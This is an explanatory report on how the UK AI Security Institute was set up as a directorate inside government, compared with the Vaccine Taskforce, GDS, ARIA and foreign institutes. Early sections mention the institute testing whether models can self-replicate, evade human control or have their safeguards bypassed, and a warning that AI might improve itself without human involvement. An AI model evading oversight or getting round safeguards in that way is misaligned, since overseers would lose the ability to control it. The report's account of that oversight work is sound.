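# The UK AI Security Institute as a startup inside government: how it was designed and how the design has worked

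## What the institute is and where it sits in British government

The UK AI Security Institute is a research organisation inside the British government. It tests frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, often before their developers release them. The government founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It has no Act of Parliament of its own, it cannot order a company to hand over a model, and it has no say in whether a model goes on sale.

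Researchers at the AI Security Institute measure how much a model helps someone attack a computer network, how well its safeguards hold against attempts to get round them, and whether it could copy itself or evade human control. On its website, the institute lists funding of £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff, priority access to public computing worth over £1.5 billion, and more than £15 million in grants for research on remedies. It gives away much of its testing software. Several other national safety institutes now run their tests on its toolkit, Inspect, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) note in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*.

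The institute's findings go first to British ministers and officials, then to allied governments and AI companies. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of senior MPs that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement. He drew on a letter from the institute, which he had asked it to publish that afternoon, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The institute wrote that "current safety techniques have significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence showed they would be adequate for much more capable systems, as The Straits Times reported in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). This is roughly how the institute is supposed to work, with its researchers reporting conclusions they cannot act on themselves to people who can.

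The institute began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, to which the government committed £100 million in April 2023. In June the government appointed the technology investor Ian Hogarth as chair (UK government, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*). The unit became the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and the AI Safety Institute in November, and it took its present name in February 2025. It belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), a ministry created in 2023, until July 2026, when Burnham abolished DSIT and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, the ministry that supports the prime minister and coordinates the others.

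### Who is in charge of what

Two people lead a British ministry, and they answer for different things. One is a minister, a politician who decides policy and chooses which business to leave to officials. Ministers answer to Parliament for everything their ministry does. According to *Ministerial accountability*, by the think tank the Institute for Government, in practice this means explaining what happened, putting it right or apologising, and in a grave case resigning.

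The other is the permanent secretary, the ministry's most senior civil servant. Permanent secretaries win their posts on merit and usually outlast the ministers they serve. They are normally also the accounting officer, the official who answers personally to Parliament for the ministry's money. The Institute for Government's *Permanent secretaries* lists four standards that spending must meet: regularity (it is lawful and Parliament has authorised it), propriety, value for money and feasibility. An accounting officer who thinks a minister's plan fails one of them can ask for a letter of direction, a formal instruction to go ahead anyway.

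Parliament does much of its questioning through select committees, cross-party groups of MPs or peers that call witnesses and publish reports. In the House of Commons, the Public Accounts Committee examines how ministries have spent their money, and other committees each follow the policy and management of one ministry.

Until July 2026 the institute was a directorate of DSIT, meaning a division of the ministry staffed by civil servants and with no separate legal existence. It could own a building, sue anybody or sign a contract only as part of the ministry. As the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) explained in its first progress report, DSIT's permanent secretary was therefore its accounting officer, DSIT's ministers answered for it in Parliament, and its spending went into DSIT's accounts under the usual Treasury controls. More unusually, Hogarth, as chair, reported jointly to the technology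 secretary and the prime minister, which gave the directorate a line to Downing Street that did not pass through the permanent secretary.

Governments that want more distance between ministers and a piece of work can set up an arm's-length body. The UK government's *Public bodies* describes three kinds:

- An executive agency, such as the Met Office, has its own administration but remains legally part of a ministry.
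- A non-departmental public body, such as the Environment Agency, works outside the ministry within a framework that ministers set.
- A non-ministerial department, such as the energy regulator Ofgem, is a department in its own right with no minister of its own.

The Cabinet Office's *Public Bodies Handbook* says the choice among them should depend on how much freedom from ministers the work requires. The institute has been none of the three.

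The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* gives the Cabinet Office responsibility for the AI Security Institute. It also creates a separate AI Taskforce at the centre of government to drive overall AI strategy. This 2026 taskforce is a different body from the Frontier AI Taskforce of 2023. The minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, attends cabinet and works across both the Cabinet Office and the business ministry, according to Penketh's *All change in government departments for the tech sector*, written for BCS, the computing profession's body. In October 2026 the institute's website still described it as a directorate of DSIT.

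### Creating a unit without an Act of Parliament

The British government can found a national institute without passing a law because ministers, unlike local councils, do not need a statute for every action. Ministers act for the Crown, which the common law (law that judges have built up through cases) treats as a legal person able to employ people, make contracts and hold property. HM Treasury's *Managing Public Money* (2025), the rulebook for public spending, states that ministers may in general do whatever legislation does not prohibit or limit. Hiring researchers, naming their organisation and appointing a chair are well within those limits.

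The extent of the power is disputed. The Court of Appeal once held that the health secretary could keep a list of people unsuitable to work with children, though no statute provided for one, because a private person could have kept the same list. In a later case Lord Justice Carnwath doubted the comparison, arguing that an organ of government may use its powers only for public benefit and for governmental purposes. *The pre-emption of Parliament*, a 2013 report by the House of Lords Constitution Committee, recounts both cases and rejects the idea, then current in the Treasury, that ministers can do anything a natural person can do unless legislation stops them. Judicial review, human rights law, the existing rights of private persons and the rules on public money also limit what ministers can do.

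Like a private person, the institute may ask an AI company for early access to a model, test it by agreement and write up the results, but it may not force the company to agree. A minister can immediately set up a unit that relies on these powers alone, but only legislation could let it compel companies to cooperate.

The legal basis for the institute's spending is unclear. Parliament votes each ministry's budget every year, and under the Treasury's rules that vote is enough authority for routine running costs such as salaries and rent. A significant new service that ministers intend to last normally needs its own Act first, and so does a new public body. Modest or temporary schemes are exempt, but only up to two years or £2.75 million a year, and the institute is well past both limits. Its spending must therefore rest on either the rule for running costs or a power that DSIT already had.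 The founding document does not name an Act and describes the money as part of the government's investment in research and development. A directorate is not a new public body, though, so ministers did not have to ask Parliament for a law before opening one.

### What the founding document promised

In November 2023, ministers presented to Parliament the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's policy paper *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*. The institute's stated mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid and unexpected advances in AI. This is a modest aim, because the institute could meet it in full even if a dangerous model went on sale, provided the government knew beforehand.

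The paper gave the institute three functions: to evaluate advanced AI systems, to carry out basic research on AI safety, and to pass information between companies, governments, academics and the public. Evaluation came first. Ministers argued that the state should do it because most testing of the most advanced models took place inside the companies that made them, to no common standard, and outsiders could not verify the results. Some tests also require secret knowledge. To judge whether a model would help somebody build a weapon, the tester has to know things that governments do not share with companies. The early evaluations would cover misuse, harm to society, the strength of safeguards, and loss of human control.

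The paper was just as explicit about the institute's limits. The institute "is not a regulator and will not determine government regulation", though its research would inform the people who do. It would not declare any system safe, and an evaluation, as the paper defines it, is not a pass/fail test. Developers would remain solely responsible for decisions to release their models. Companies would share information voluntarily. The wording was tentative on access to unreleased models, which mattered most. The leading companies had pledged to give the taskforce priority access, and the government would "seek" the same for the institute.

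There is a case for this restraint. If the institute had certified models as safe, it would have been vouching for something nobody knew how to establish, and the paper conceded that evaluations might miss the limits of a model's abilities. Giving it the power to block releases would have required a statute, a procedure and probably a right of appeal, all of which take time. But the restraint also left the institute dependent on the companies it examines.

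The taskforce had also been responsible for finding uses for AI in public services and building up Britain's AI industry. Those jobs stayed in DSIT as policy work, so the institute did not have to promote the technology it was testing. Ministers called the institute permanent and promised to continue the taskforce's 2024–25 level of funding every year to the end of the decade, as long as the institute could show that it still needed the money. But they made that promise in a policy paper, which does not bind later governments, and their government lost office in July 2024.

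### "Like a startup in the government"

The institute's leaders say on its website that they designed it "like a startup in the government", to combine the authority of the state with the expertise and agility of the private sector. The taskforce that preceded it was already calling itself a start-up inside government in September 2023, in a report that also said it "plays by the same rules as the rest of government". Those two descriptions are hard to reconcile, because a startup can pay what it likes, hire whom it likes and drop a plan overnight, while a directorate has civil service pay, Treasury controls and a minister.

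As a slogan the phrase is too loose to judge. It is easier to assess as six separate choices, any of which the government could have made differently:

- Its legal form was a directorate, the quickest to set up and the closest to ministers.
- For leaders, ministers looked largely outside the career civil service. The chair is a technology investor, the vice-chair once led the governance team at OpenAI, and one of the two research directors came from Google DeepMind.
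- Hiring meant competing with AI companies for a small pool of researchers while offering them less money.
- Outside advice came at first from a board that put AI scientists such as Yoshua Bengio alongside the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency.
- The institute's location was London, close to ministers, with a later office in San Francisco, close to the companies.
- As for powers, it had none in law and worked by agreement.

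The design choices can be adopted separately. A government could copy the institute's hiring but reject its legal form, or keep the legal form and add legal powers. The following chapters judge the choices one at a time, using the same three measures.

Speed is the time from a decision to a result, counted in days or weeks. The taskforce reported in September 2023 that in 11 weeks it had gone from one frontier AI researcher with three years' experience to a team with more than 50 years' combined experience. That is fast recruitment for a government, but recruitment is an input to the unit's work. A completed test of a model, or a ministry's decision that relied on one, is better evidence of speed.

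The institute has authority to the extent that companies and ministries do what it asks. Its authority shows in whether companies hand over models before release, how long testers get with them, and whether anyone makes changes because of the findings. The institute can lose this authority without any change in the law. In September 2026 the White House asked the leading AI companies to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, and conclude that the institute can no longer take it for granted.

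The institute's accountability depends on who can question it, correct it and stop it. The signs of accountability are a named person or committee for each power and some evidence that they have used it. Select committees can question the ministers and officials responsible. Ministers can correct the institute's course, and an accounting officer can hold up its spending until a minister gives a written instruction. Ministers could also close the institute without asking Parliament for a law, since they set it up without one.

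## Earlier British attempts to build fast units inside government

British ministers had set up fast units staffed partly by outsiders several times before 2023. The most similar to the institute are the Government Digital Service, which rebuilt the state's websites, the Vaccine Taskforce, which bought Covid-19 vaccines, and a few small data and AI teams around the prime minister. Ministers created all of them without an Act of Parliament.

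### The Government Digital Service

In 2010 the government ran hundreds of websites and bought most of its technology from a few large suppliers. Martha Lane Fox, an internet entrepreneur, reviewed the websites for the Cabinet Office minister Francis Maude. She recommended a single site and a chief executive with authority over every ministry's online services. Maude set up the Government Digital Service (GDS) in the Cabinet Office in 2011, and Mike Bracken came from The Guardian to run it. Bracken formally worked in the Cabinet Office's efficiency group, but his real authority came from Maude.

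The Government Digital Service (GDS) hired its own designers and programmers, where ministries had mostly paid contractors. Its first large product, GOV.UK, replaced the government's two main websites in October 2012. The most important rule change was that ministries had to ask the Cabinet Office for permission to run larger technology projects. GDS reviewed the requests, so it could hold up money for a service it thought badly designed.

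That power lasted as long as a minister would defend a refusal against angry colleagues. Maude left the Cabinet Office in May 2015, and Bracken resigned that summer, as did several of his senior staff. The Treasury gave GDS £450 million that autumn, so money was not the problem. But in 2017 the National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament, criticised GDS for struggling to show the value of its flagship schemes, including Verify, an online identity service. In 2021 ministers handed strategy and standards to a separate Central Digital and Data Office. A new government moved both units to DSIT in 2024 and merged them in 2025 under the name GDS.

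### The Vaccine Taskforce

In spring 2020 the health ministry could not search for vaccines and run the pandemic response at the same time. Sir Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, assembled a board of outside experts, which first met formally on 3 April. He and his colleagues soon saw that the work needed a team with authority to make decisions, not just give advice, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's (2025) opening statement to the public inquiry into Covid-19. Alok Sharma, the business secretary, launched the Vaccine Taskforce on 17 April inside his ministry, the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy (BEIS).

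In May the prime minister, Boris Johnson, offered the chair to Kate Bingham, a venture capitalist who builds biotechnology companies. *First Witness Statement of Dame Catherine Bingham* (2025) lists her conditions: a clear mandate with a direct line to the prime minister, a base in BEIS with rapid decisions, a dedicated budget, a six-month term, and sign-off on all communications. She took no pay. There was no open competition for the post. Bingham had known Johnson at university, and her husband was a Treasury minister.

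Bingham worked with a director general, Nick Elliott, a former army officer whom the head of the civil service had chosen. She appointed the industry experts, and he built the Whitehall team that kept the work legally and procedurally correct. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into preparations for potential COVID-19 vaccines* (2020) put the unit's staff at the equivalent of 201.7 full-time workers in December 2020, of whom 79.9 came from outside the civil service. Even this unit, the model of one led by outsiders, therefore drew about three-fifths of its staff from the civil service, and these officials knew how to get Treasury approval for contracts.

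Bingham reported to Johnson and was not accountable to BEIS or the health ministry, while Elliott, the taskforce's other leader, answered to the BEIS accounting officer for its performance. Officials agreed the details of Elliott's responsibilities only in November 2020, after the taskforce had signed four of its first five contracts.

BEIS, the Treasury and the Cabinet Office also changed how they approved its spending, as the National Audit Office set out:

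| Control | Usual rule in BEIS | Rule for the Vaccine Taskforce |
|---|---|---|
| Largest investment BEIS could approve without the Treasury | £70 million | £150 million |
| Largest commercial purchase without Cabinet Office approval | £10 million | £50 million |
| Time for the BEIS investment committee to decide | Four weeks | Seven to nine days |
| Final approval of the largest investments | The Treasury, then the relevant ministers | One panel of four ministers |

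Every proposal still needed a full business case and a full accounting officer assessment. Officials and ministers did the usual checks faster, with more of them in the same room.

These changes also came fairly late. Ministers formed their panel in August and the Treasury raised the spending limit in September. By the end of August the taskforce already had outline deals for five vaccines, according to the dates in the UK government's *A review of the Vaccine Taskforce*. Most of the binding contracts came later, so quick approvals did matter when large sums were at stake. But the early speed must have had other causes, most plausibly people who knew the drug companies and a prime minister who wanted a deal.

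The taskforce started with about 190 candidate vaccines, discarded any that could not enter trials in 2020, and shortlisted 23. By 8 December it had contracts for 267 million doses at an expected cost of £2.9 billion. It had agreed to pay £914 million of that before the regulator approved anything, and only one of the five contracts provided for a full refund if the vaccine failed. In June BEIS had estimated the chance of success at between 26% and 77%. The regulator approved the Pfizer vaccine on 2 December, and the health service gave the first dose six days later.

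It is hard to know how much of this to credit to the taskforce's design. *Module 4 Chair’s Statement*, Hallett's summary of the Covid inquiry's findings on vaccines, praises the taskforce but also credits decades of earlier research, Britain's clinical trial system and an inventive regulator. Drug companies also had enormous incentives of their own. The government's review compares signing dates across countries, and Britain's record is mixed. It signed with AstraZeneca three months before the European Union but only three days before the United States. It signed with Moderna after the EU, the US, Canada and Israel.

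Officials kept the search for Covid treatments out of the taskforce so that the taskforce could concentrate on vaccines. In closing argument at the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025), one lawyer called the treatments programme slower, more bureaucratic and more limited in its results than the vaccine programme. This is some evidence for the taskforce model, but it is not conclusive, because a British trial outside the taskforce identified dexamethasone, a cheap steroid that had saved an estimated million lives worldwide by March 2021, according to Hallett's statement.

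### What the speed cost in scrutiny

The taskforce's reports on individual vaccines used no common scoring system, which made it harder for the auditors to compare how it had chosen each one. Officials replied that ministers were deciding as information arrived and could not compare the candidates side by side. Public Health England, the agency that stored and distributed vaccines, complained that no one on the taskforce's senior boards had experience of running a vaccination programme. The agency and the health service got regular senior representation only in September 2020.

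Conflicts of interest drew more public criticism. People who understand the vaccine business tend to have financial or personal ties to it. By December 2020, 38 members of the taskforce had registered at least one conflict. *Conflicts of interest among the UK government's covid-19 advisers*, an article in the medical journal The BMJ, reported that some taskforce advisers had financial interests in companies receiving government contracts. When the journal asked for details such as lists of members' interests, officials refused or did not reply.

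Bingham describes the checks on her as thorough. She left two outside bodies, and during 2020 and for a year after she left the taskforce, her firm suspended vaccine trades in a public fund it managed. As far as she knew, nobody in the taskforce was involved with a Covid vaccine company. People outside government could not see the declarations, so they could not check whether the controls worked, though she may well be right that they did.

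The taskforce's spending on PR also caused a row. Civil Service World's *Vaccine task force signs £670,000 deal for PR consultants* reported that Bingham had insisted on hiring the consultants despite concerns that they duplicated the work of BEIS press officers. Baroness Hayter asked in the House of Lords on 10 November 2020 which accounting officer had signed off the expenditure, according to Hansard's *Covid-19* (2020), the official record of the debate. The question was fair, because Bingham set the strategy but stood outside the ministry's chain of command. In the same debate, another peer asked why Bingham had got the job when she had a clear conflict of interest, and the minister answered that she had declared her interests in the normal way.

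Bingham says the official press operation was unfit for the job. BEIS and No 10 both had to approve each interview, and the opportunity had often passed by the time they did. The Cabinet Office also blocked advertising for a register of trial volunteers, although the taskforce's approved budget already covered it. She attributes much of the hostile coverage of her to private briefings from No 10 and the health ministry. If she is right, the prime minister's backing did not protect her even from people in No 10, and her condition about controlling communications had failed within months.

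### After the first chair left

Bingham left in December 2020, a month later than planned. Her deputy, Clive Dix, a pharmaceutical executive, took over and told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that he chaired the taskforce until April 2021. The government's review leaves him out and goes straight from Bingham to the next chair, Sir Richard Sykes. Bingham says Dix never received a letter of engagement, did not get the authority or cooperation she had been given, and resigned for that reason. She says civil servants then removed the industry experts and went back to treating companies as adversaries.

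In August 2021 the taskforce became a joint unit of BEIS and the health ministry, and it closed in September 2022. The Office for Life Sciences took over its work on British manufacturing. Buying vaccines became a permanent function of the UK Health Security Agency (2025), which describes the taskforce as one of its predecessors.

Bingham has a stake in the matter, and the later record is better than her account suggests. The taskforce ordered another 60 million Pfizer doses in April 2021 and had supplies ready when the booster campaign began that September. By the end of October 2021, 4% of vaccine doses in England had been wasted. But ministers cancelled a contract with the vaccine maker Valneva in September 2021, seven months before the regulator approved its vaccine. Officials could evidently run a steady purchasing programme after the emergency, but Bingham complains that they had lost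 the people who could judge a new product and whom the companies trusted.

### Data and AI teams around the prime minister

The data teams grew out of a different frustration, which was that prime ministers were making decisions using slow, incomplete figures that came through several ministries. In 2020 Johnson's adviser Dominic Cummings pushed for a data science team inside No 10. Laura Gilbert, a physicist who had worked in technology companies, led the team, known as 10DS. It was small, but it continued after Cummings left that November because it was useful to whoever was prime minister.

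In November 2023 the deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, announced an Incubator for AI in the Cabinet Office, also under Gilbert. Its engineers built software for ministries and public services. Both teams hired technical specialists to write tools in-house instead of commissioning them. Their main privilege was their position at the centre of government, and they had nothing like the vaccine team's special spending rules. Dowden lost office in July 2024, and the new government moved the incubator to DSIT that month. It folded the incubator into the enlarged GDS in January 2025.

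Some officials have worked in several units of this kind. The institute's chief strategy officer, Nate Burnikell, worked in the Covid-19 taskforce that No 10 and the Cabinet Office ran jointly, a supply chains unit, and the taskforce that set up the Homes for Ukraine scheme, according to the UK government's *Nate Burnikell*. He then became head of safety in the Foundation Model Taskforce.

### What ministers copied in 2023, and what they could not

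Ministers chose the Vaccine Taskforce as their model before they had a chair for the AI unit. The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, from April 2023, set out plans for the unit to spend its money on AI infrastructure and on buying systems for public services, with the first pilots due within six months, and to promote safe AI across the economy. Matt Clifford, chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a state funder of high-risk science, would advise until ministers appointed a chair.

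The comparison was reasonable for that job, because buying technology for the health service and schools resembles buying vaccines. By June the emphasis had shifted to safety research, and by November the work on public services had moved elsewhere in DSIT. The institute had inherited a model designed for procurement, although it no longer did any significant procurement.

Several features did carry over. The AI taskforce had an outside chair, Ian Hogarth, with a line to the prime minister. It mixed officials with specialists inside an existing ministry, and it was funded before it had a detailed plan. On the day it named Hogarth, the government also announced how it would handle his conflicts of interest, which looks like a lesson from 2020.

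It is less clear that the faster approvals carried over. In June 2023 the UK government promised the AI taskforce the "same agility and delegated authority" as its predecessor. In 2020 that authority had meant up to £150 million per investment and a decision within nine days, but the 2023 announcement gave no spending limit or timetable for decisions. Three months later the taskforce said it followed the same rules as the rest of government.

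The most important feature that could not carry over at all was the target. DSIT told the inquiry that the Vaccine Taskforce succeeded partly because it had a single, clear and measurable objective, which was to get a vaccine to the people who needed it by the end of 2020, if possible. An independent regulator would decide whether each vaccine worked, and anybody could see whether the deadline had passed. The institute's aim of minimising surprise has no deadline, and no regulator certifies that a government has been adequately forewarned.

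The vaccine team also had much more to offer companies. It had £4.6 billion in funding up to March 2022, according to the National Audit Office's *The rollout of the COVID-19 vaccination programme in England* (2022). It could pay in advance, help with clinical trials and promise to cover legal claims, and in four of its first five contracts that promise had no upper limit. The AI taskforce had £100 million and wanted access to products that AI companies were already building with far more money of their own.

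Bingham worked unpaid for seven months and Dix volunteered his services, which people will do in an emergency with an end in sight. A permanent institute has to pay its specialists, replace those who leave, and keep ministers interested in years when nothing goes badly wrong.

The taskforce also had one open-ended goal, to make Britain more resilient in future pandemics, which is closer to the institute's work than buying vaccines is. Under the same chair and prime minister, it did far worse on this goal than on buying vaccines, which had a deadline. In May 2020 BEIS announced £93 million to expand a vaccine manufacturing centre in Oxfordshire and open it a year early, in summer 2021. By that August full operation had slipped to early 2022. The centre's board sold it to an American company, Catalent, which paused the work in November 2022. Bingham concedes that "we did not succeed in building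 permanent pandemic capabilities in the UK". The government's review is more positive, citing more than £405 million of investment in manufacturing and a partnership with Moderna to build a plant.

### How fast units age

The usual account of these units is that they depend on one powerful sponsor and fade when the sponsor leaves. GDS fits this well, but the Vaccine Taskforce does not quite, because Johnson remained prime minister until September 2022, almost two years after Bingham left. Her authority came from a personal agreement with him during an emergency, and by her account nobody renewed it for her successor. A unit can therefore lose its sponsor's attention while the sponsor is still in office. The No 10 data team outlasted the adviser who had pushed for it.

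The more consistent pattern is for an ordinary ministry to absorb the unit, as happened to the Vaccine Taskforce and the AI incubator, while GDS was repeatedly reorganised. This is not always a failure. A country that needs vaccines every year should probably have a permanent office to buy them rather than an emergency taskforce. Absorption does damage when the unit loses its unusual staff and keeps only the routine work. In a statement, Hallett warns that Britain must not let its wartime-style capability wither, and recommends a standing panel of pharmaceutical experts to oversee preparations for the next pandemic. Vallance had assembled a board of such experts in a few weeks in 2020.

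The institute has continued since its first sponsor, Rishi Sunak, left office as prime minister. It is more vulnerable than the Vaccine Taskforce in one respect, because it cannot finish its job and hand over what remains. If a ministry absorbed it and its researchers left, the government would still have an office responsible for AI security but might no longer be able to test AI models.

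## Choosing a legal form: directorate, agency or independent body

The Government Digital Service and the Vaccine Taskforce were both parts of ministries, so ministers could reorganise them at will. A government that wants a technical unit to last can choose a legal form that is harder to change, but such a unit usually takes longer to set up. In 2023 British ministers chose the form that was quickest to set up and gave the unit the least protection.

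### Five possible forms

A British government can choose from roughly five legal forms for a body that tests AI models. In each, whoever employs the staff also signs the contracts.

| Form | Example | Employs staff and signs contracts | Controls the budget | Appoints the head | Can close it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directorate | The institute | The ministry | The ministry's permanent secretary | The ministry, with ministers choosing the chair | Ministers |
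| Executive agency | Driver and Vehicle Licensing Agency | The ministry, acting through the agency | The agency's chief executive, within limits the ministry sets | The ministry | Ministers |
| Non-departmental public body created by statute | Advanced Research and Invention Agency | The body itself | The body's board, out of a grant from ministers | Ministers appoint the chair, and the board usually appoints the chief executive | Parliament, or ministers using a power in the founding Act |
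| Unit inside an intelligence agency | National Cyber Security Centre, in GCHQ | GCHQ | GCHQ, out of a budget the intelligence agencies share | GCHQ | GCHQ and ministers |
| Body with an outside host | Singapore's AI Safety Institute, at a university | The host | The host, under a funding agreement | The host | The host or the funder, by ending the agreement |

Unlike a directorate, an executive agency has a chief executive, a published agreement with its ministry and its own annual accounts, but the two forms are otherwise much alike. Ministers closed Public Health England, an executive agency with thousands of staff, in October 2021 without an Act of Parliament. If the institute had become an agency, outsiders would have learned more about its spending, but ministers could have abolished it almost as easily as a directorate.

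A statutory body has its own legal existence, and Cabinet Office guidance treats creating one as a last resort. The body's work must pass at least one of three tests: it is technical and needs outside expertise, it has to be visibly free of politics, or it establishes facts independently of ministers. Testing AI models arguably passes all three, so the institute was a plausible candidate for independence from the start under the government's criteria.

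The National Cyber Security Centre is the nearest British precedent for an organisation that needs both secrecy and openness. Ministers put it inside GCHQ in 2016, and it draws on intelligence while publishing advice and dealing openly with companies. But freedom of information law does not cover GCHQ, and GCHQ generally hires only British citizens, which would be a serious handicap in AI research.

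A university or a standards laboratory could take on the work without a new law, hire on its own terms and publish as it normally does. But it would be poorly suited to tests that involve weapons secrets, and the work would last only as long as the funding agreement.

### What being a directorate meant

Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, established the institute on 2 November 2023, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Established AI Safety Institute*. She did so through a policy paper, so no law set the institute's purposes or gave anyone a right to object if a later minister changed them.

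Ian Hogarth was the institute's chair, but the institute had no board with legal powers. A statutory body's board makes decisions in the body's name and has legal duties for how it does so, whereas the institute's advisory board could only advise. Every decision legally belonged to the technology secretary or an official acting on the secretary's behalf, and when the institute published a test result, the ministry was legally the publisher. Donelan (2024), replying to the chair of a House of Lords committee, acknowledged that the committee wanted stronger governance and transparency in DSIT and the institute to guard against regulatory capture, in which officials come to see things as the industry does.

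The institute was a very small item in the government's research and development budget, which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's founding paper said would reach £20 billion the following year. *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a joint position paper by the Tony Blair Institute and people from industry, universities and civil society, put the AI Security Institute's funding at £400 million to the end of the decade. Existing regulators had received £10 million to build up their AI skills. The paper also asked the institute to be more open about how much it received and where the money went. An executive agency or a statutory body would have had to publish its own accounts, but a directorate's spending can be included in the ministry's totals without being shown separately.

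In return, the institute had access to classified information and to ministers from its first day. According to the founding paper, it would draw on specialists in defence and national security. Its staff were civil servants with security clearance, so they could work with these specialists as colleagues. The institute could also send what it learned directly to DSIT's Central AI Risk Function, which tracked AI risks for the rest of government.

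Directorates are also very easy to move. By December 2024, DSIT had taken in several digital teams from other ministries. The staff were already working as part of DSIT, though their payroll would not transfer until the following summer and the formal budget change was still to come. Sarah Munby, DSIT's permanent secretary, told MPs that month that "for all effective purposes, I am the accounting officer for that spend now" (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Work of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*, 2024).

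### The Advanced Research and Invention Agency

In the same period, ministers were creating a statutory body, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds scientific projects that are likely to fail but would matter a great deal if they worked. Kwasi Kwarteng, then business secretary, announced it on 19 February 2021 with a budget of £800 million. Its Act became law on 24 February 2022, and it opened on 25 January 2023. ARIA took 23 months to go from announcement to opening, while the AI taskforce took just over six months to go from its first funding to becoming the institute and was at work for most of that time.

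The parliamentary process accounts for only about half of ARIA's delay. Ministers also lost time in 2022 when their first choice as chief executive, Peter Highnam of DARPA, the American defence research agency, withdrew before he started. A statutory body cannot do much until someone has the authority to run it, whereas a directorate can act under its ministry's authority.

The Act gave ARIA a good deal of protection. Ministers decide the size of its grant, but they can give it directions only on grounds of national security, so they cannot tell it which projects to fund. They cannot dissolve it until ten years after the Act passed, and then only with Parliament's approval. Thirteen days after ARIA opened, the government broke up BEIS, the ministry that sponsored it. ARIA got a new sponsor, DSIT, but kept its board, contracts and legal duties.

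ARIA is also exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to ask for official documents. Ministers argued that answering requests would burden a small organisation, and critics replied that DARPA, the model for ARIA, has to answer them. The National Audit Office still audits ARIA. The institute had no such exemption because it was part of a ministry, although officials could refuse requests on national security or commercial grounds. An independent body can therefore be less open than a directorate if Parliament exempts it.

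Peter Kyle, who became technology secretary in July 2024, told the same committee of MPs that he would always defend ARIA's freedom "to do things that will even make me uncomfortable". A minister can say this more easily about ARIA than about the institute. ARIA funds scientists and needs very little from ministers apart from its grant, whereas the institute needs classified information, help with foreign governments, and ministers who will read and act on its results. ARIA is good evidence that the statutory route works and of roughly how long it takes, but much weaker evidence that the institute would have done its job as well at the same distance from ministers.

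### What other governments chose

Other governments have mostly put their AI institutes inside something that already existed.

The United States placed its institute in the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a non-regulatory agency of the Commerce Department that has set technical standards for over a century. Japan chose the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public agency under its economy ministry, and in 2024 Singapore gave the role to a research centre at Nanyang Technological University. Canada put its institute in its industry ministry but runs research through the National Research Council and CIFAR, a research charity. The European Union's AI Office is part of the European Commission, which makes it the closest in form to the British directorate.

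None of the five created a new statutory body. But the AI Office enforces the EU's AI Act, under which the Commission can demand access to models and fine their developers. Legal form and powers are therefore separate choices, and a unit inside an ordinary bureaucracy can have strong powers if the legislature grants them.

Having a respected host did not protect the American institute from ministers either. In June 2025 the commerce secretary renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and changed its emphasis, which did not require a vote in Congress. A year later the House Science Committee approved a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte that would put the centre into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). In 2024 British ministers had raised the question of putting their own institute into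 law, from a similar starting point.

### The case for keeping the institute in a ministry

Speed is the most obvious argument for setting up the institute as a directorate. Had ministers taken ARIA's route in April 2023 and kept to its pace, the institute would have opened in March 2025. Several generations of frontier models appeared in the meantime, and a government without testers would have learned about them from the companies' own reports. That was an excellent reason to begin as a directorate, but speed doesn't justify keeping that form now that the institute exists, because its researchers can carry on working while Parliament passes a law to change it.

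Other British public bodies have started work before getting a statutory basis. Britain's nuclear safety inspectors worked as an agency within the Health and Safety Executive from 2011 and became the Office for Nuclear Regulation, a statutory body, in 2014. That same year, ministers appointed a National Data Guardian to advise on the use of patients' records, and an Act of 2018 made the role statutory.

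The nuclear inspectors also show that secrecy alone does not require a directorate. They are not part of a ministry, but the law and their security clearances allow them to handle some of the most sensitive information in the country. An independent AI institute would need similar arrangements with the intelligence agencies. These would take effort to negotiate and might well be slower in daily use than a conversation between colleagues.

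A body outside government would find it harder to reproduce the institute's influence. In September 2026, when the White House asked AI companies to withhold new models from the institute, British ministers took up the matter themselves. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026) told Parliament that the government had worked with the companies and the US government to keep the institute's early access. The talks ran from a gathering of AI developers at Dumfries House in Scotland to the United Nations General Assembly in New York. By 12 October the institute was testing new models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. It was also helping to plan how the government should respond when AI agents cause serious harm, work that ministers normally give to their own officials.

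The companies do not seem to have minded dealing with part of the state. Earlier in 2026, the institute was the only body outside the United States to get early access to Anthropic's Mythos models. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) attributes this to trust in the institute. Some of that trust must come from the quality of its researchers, who could have been just as good in another kind of body. But a company that shares an unreleased model with the institute also gets a hearing in the British government, which an independent laboratory would be less able to offer.

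The law can still oblige ministers to listen to an outside body. The Climate Change Committee, an independent statutory body, reports on the government's progress every year, and ministers must respond in Parliament. This works well for published annual advice, but it would work less well for a warning about a model that a company plans to release next week.

### The case for more distance

The argument for independence is that ministers have a conflict of interest. They want AI companies to invest in Britain and good relations with Washington, but they also control the people who might find that an American company's model is dangerous. Even if no minister has ever altered a test result, a reader of a reassuring report from such a unit cannot tell whether it reflects the tests or the ministers' interests.

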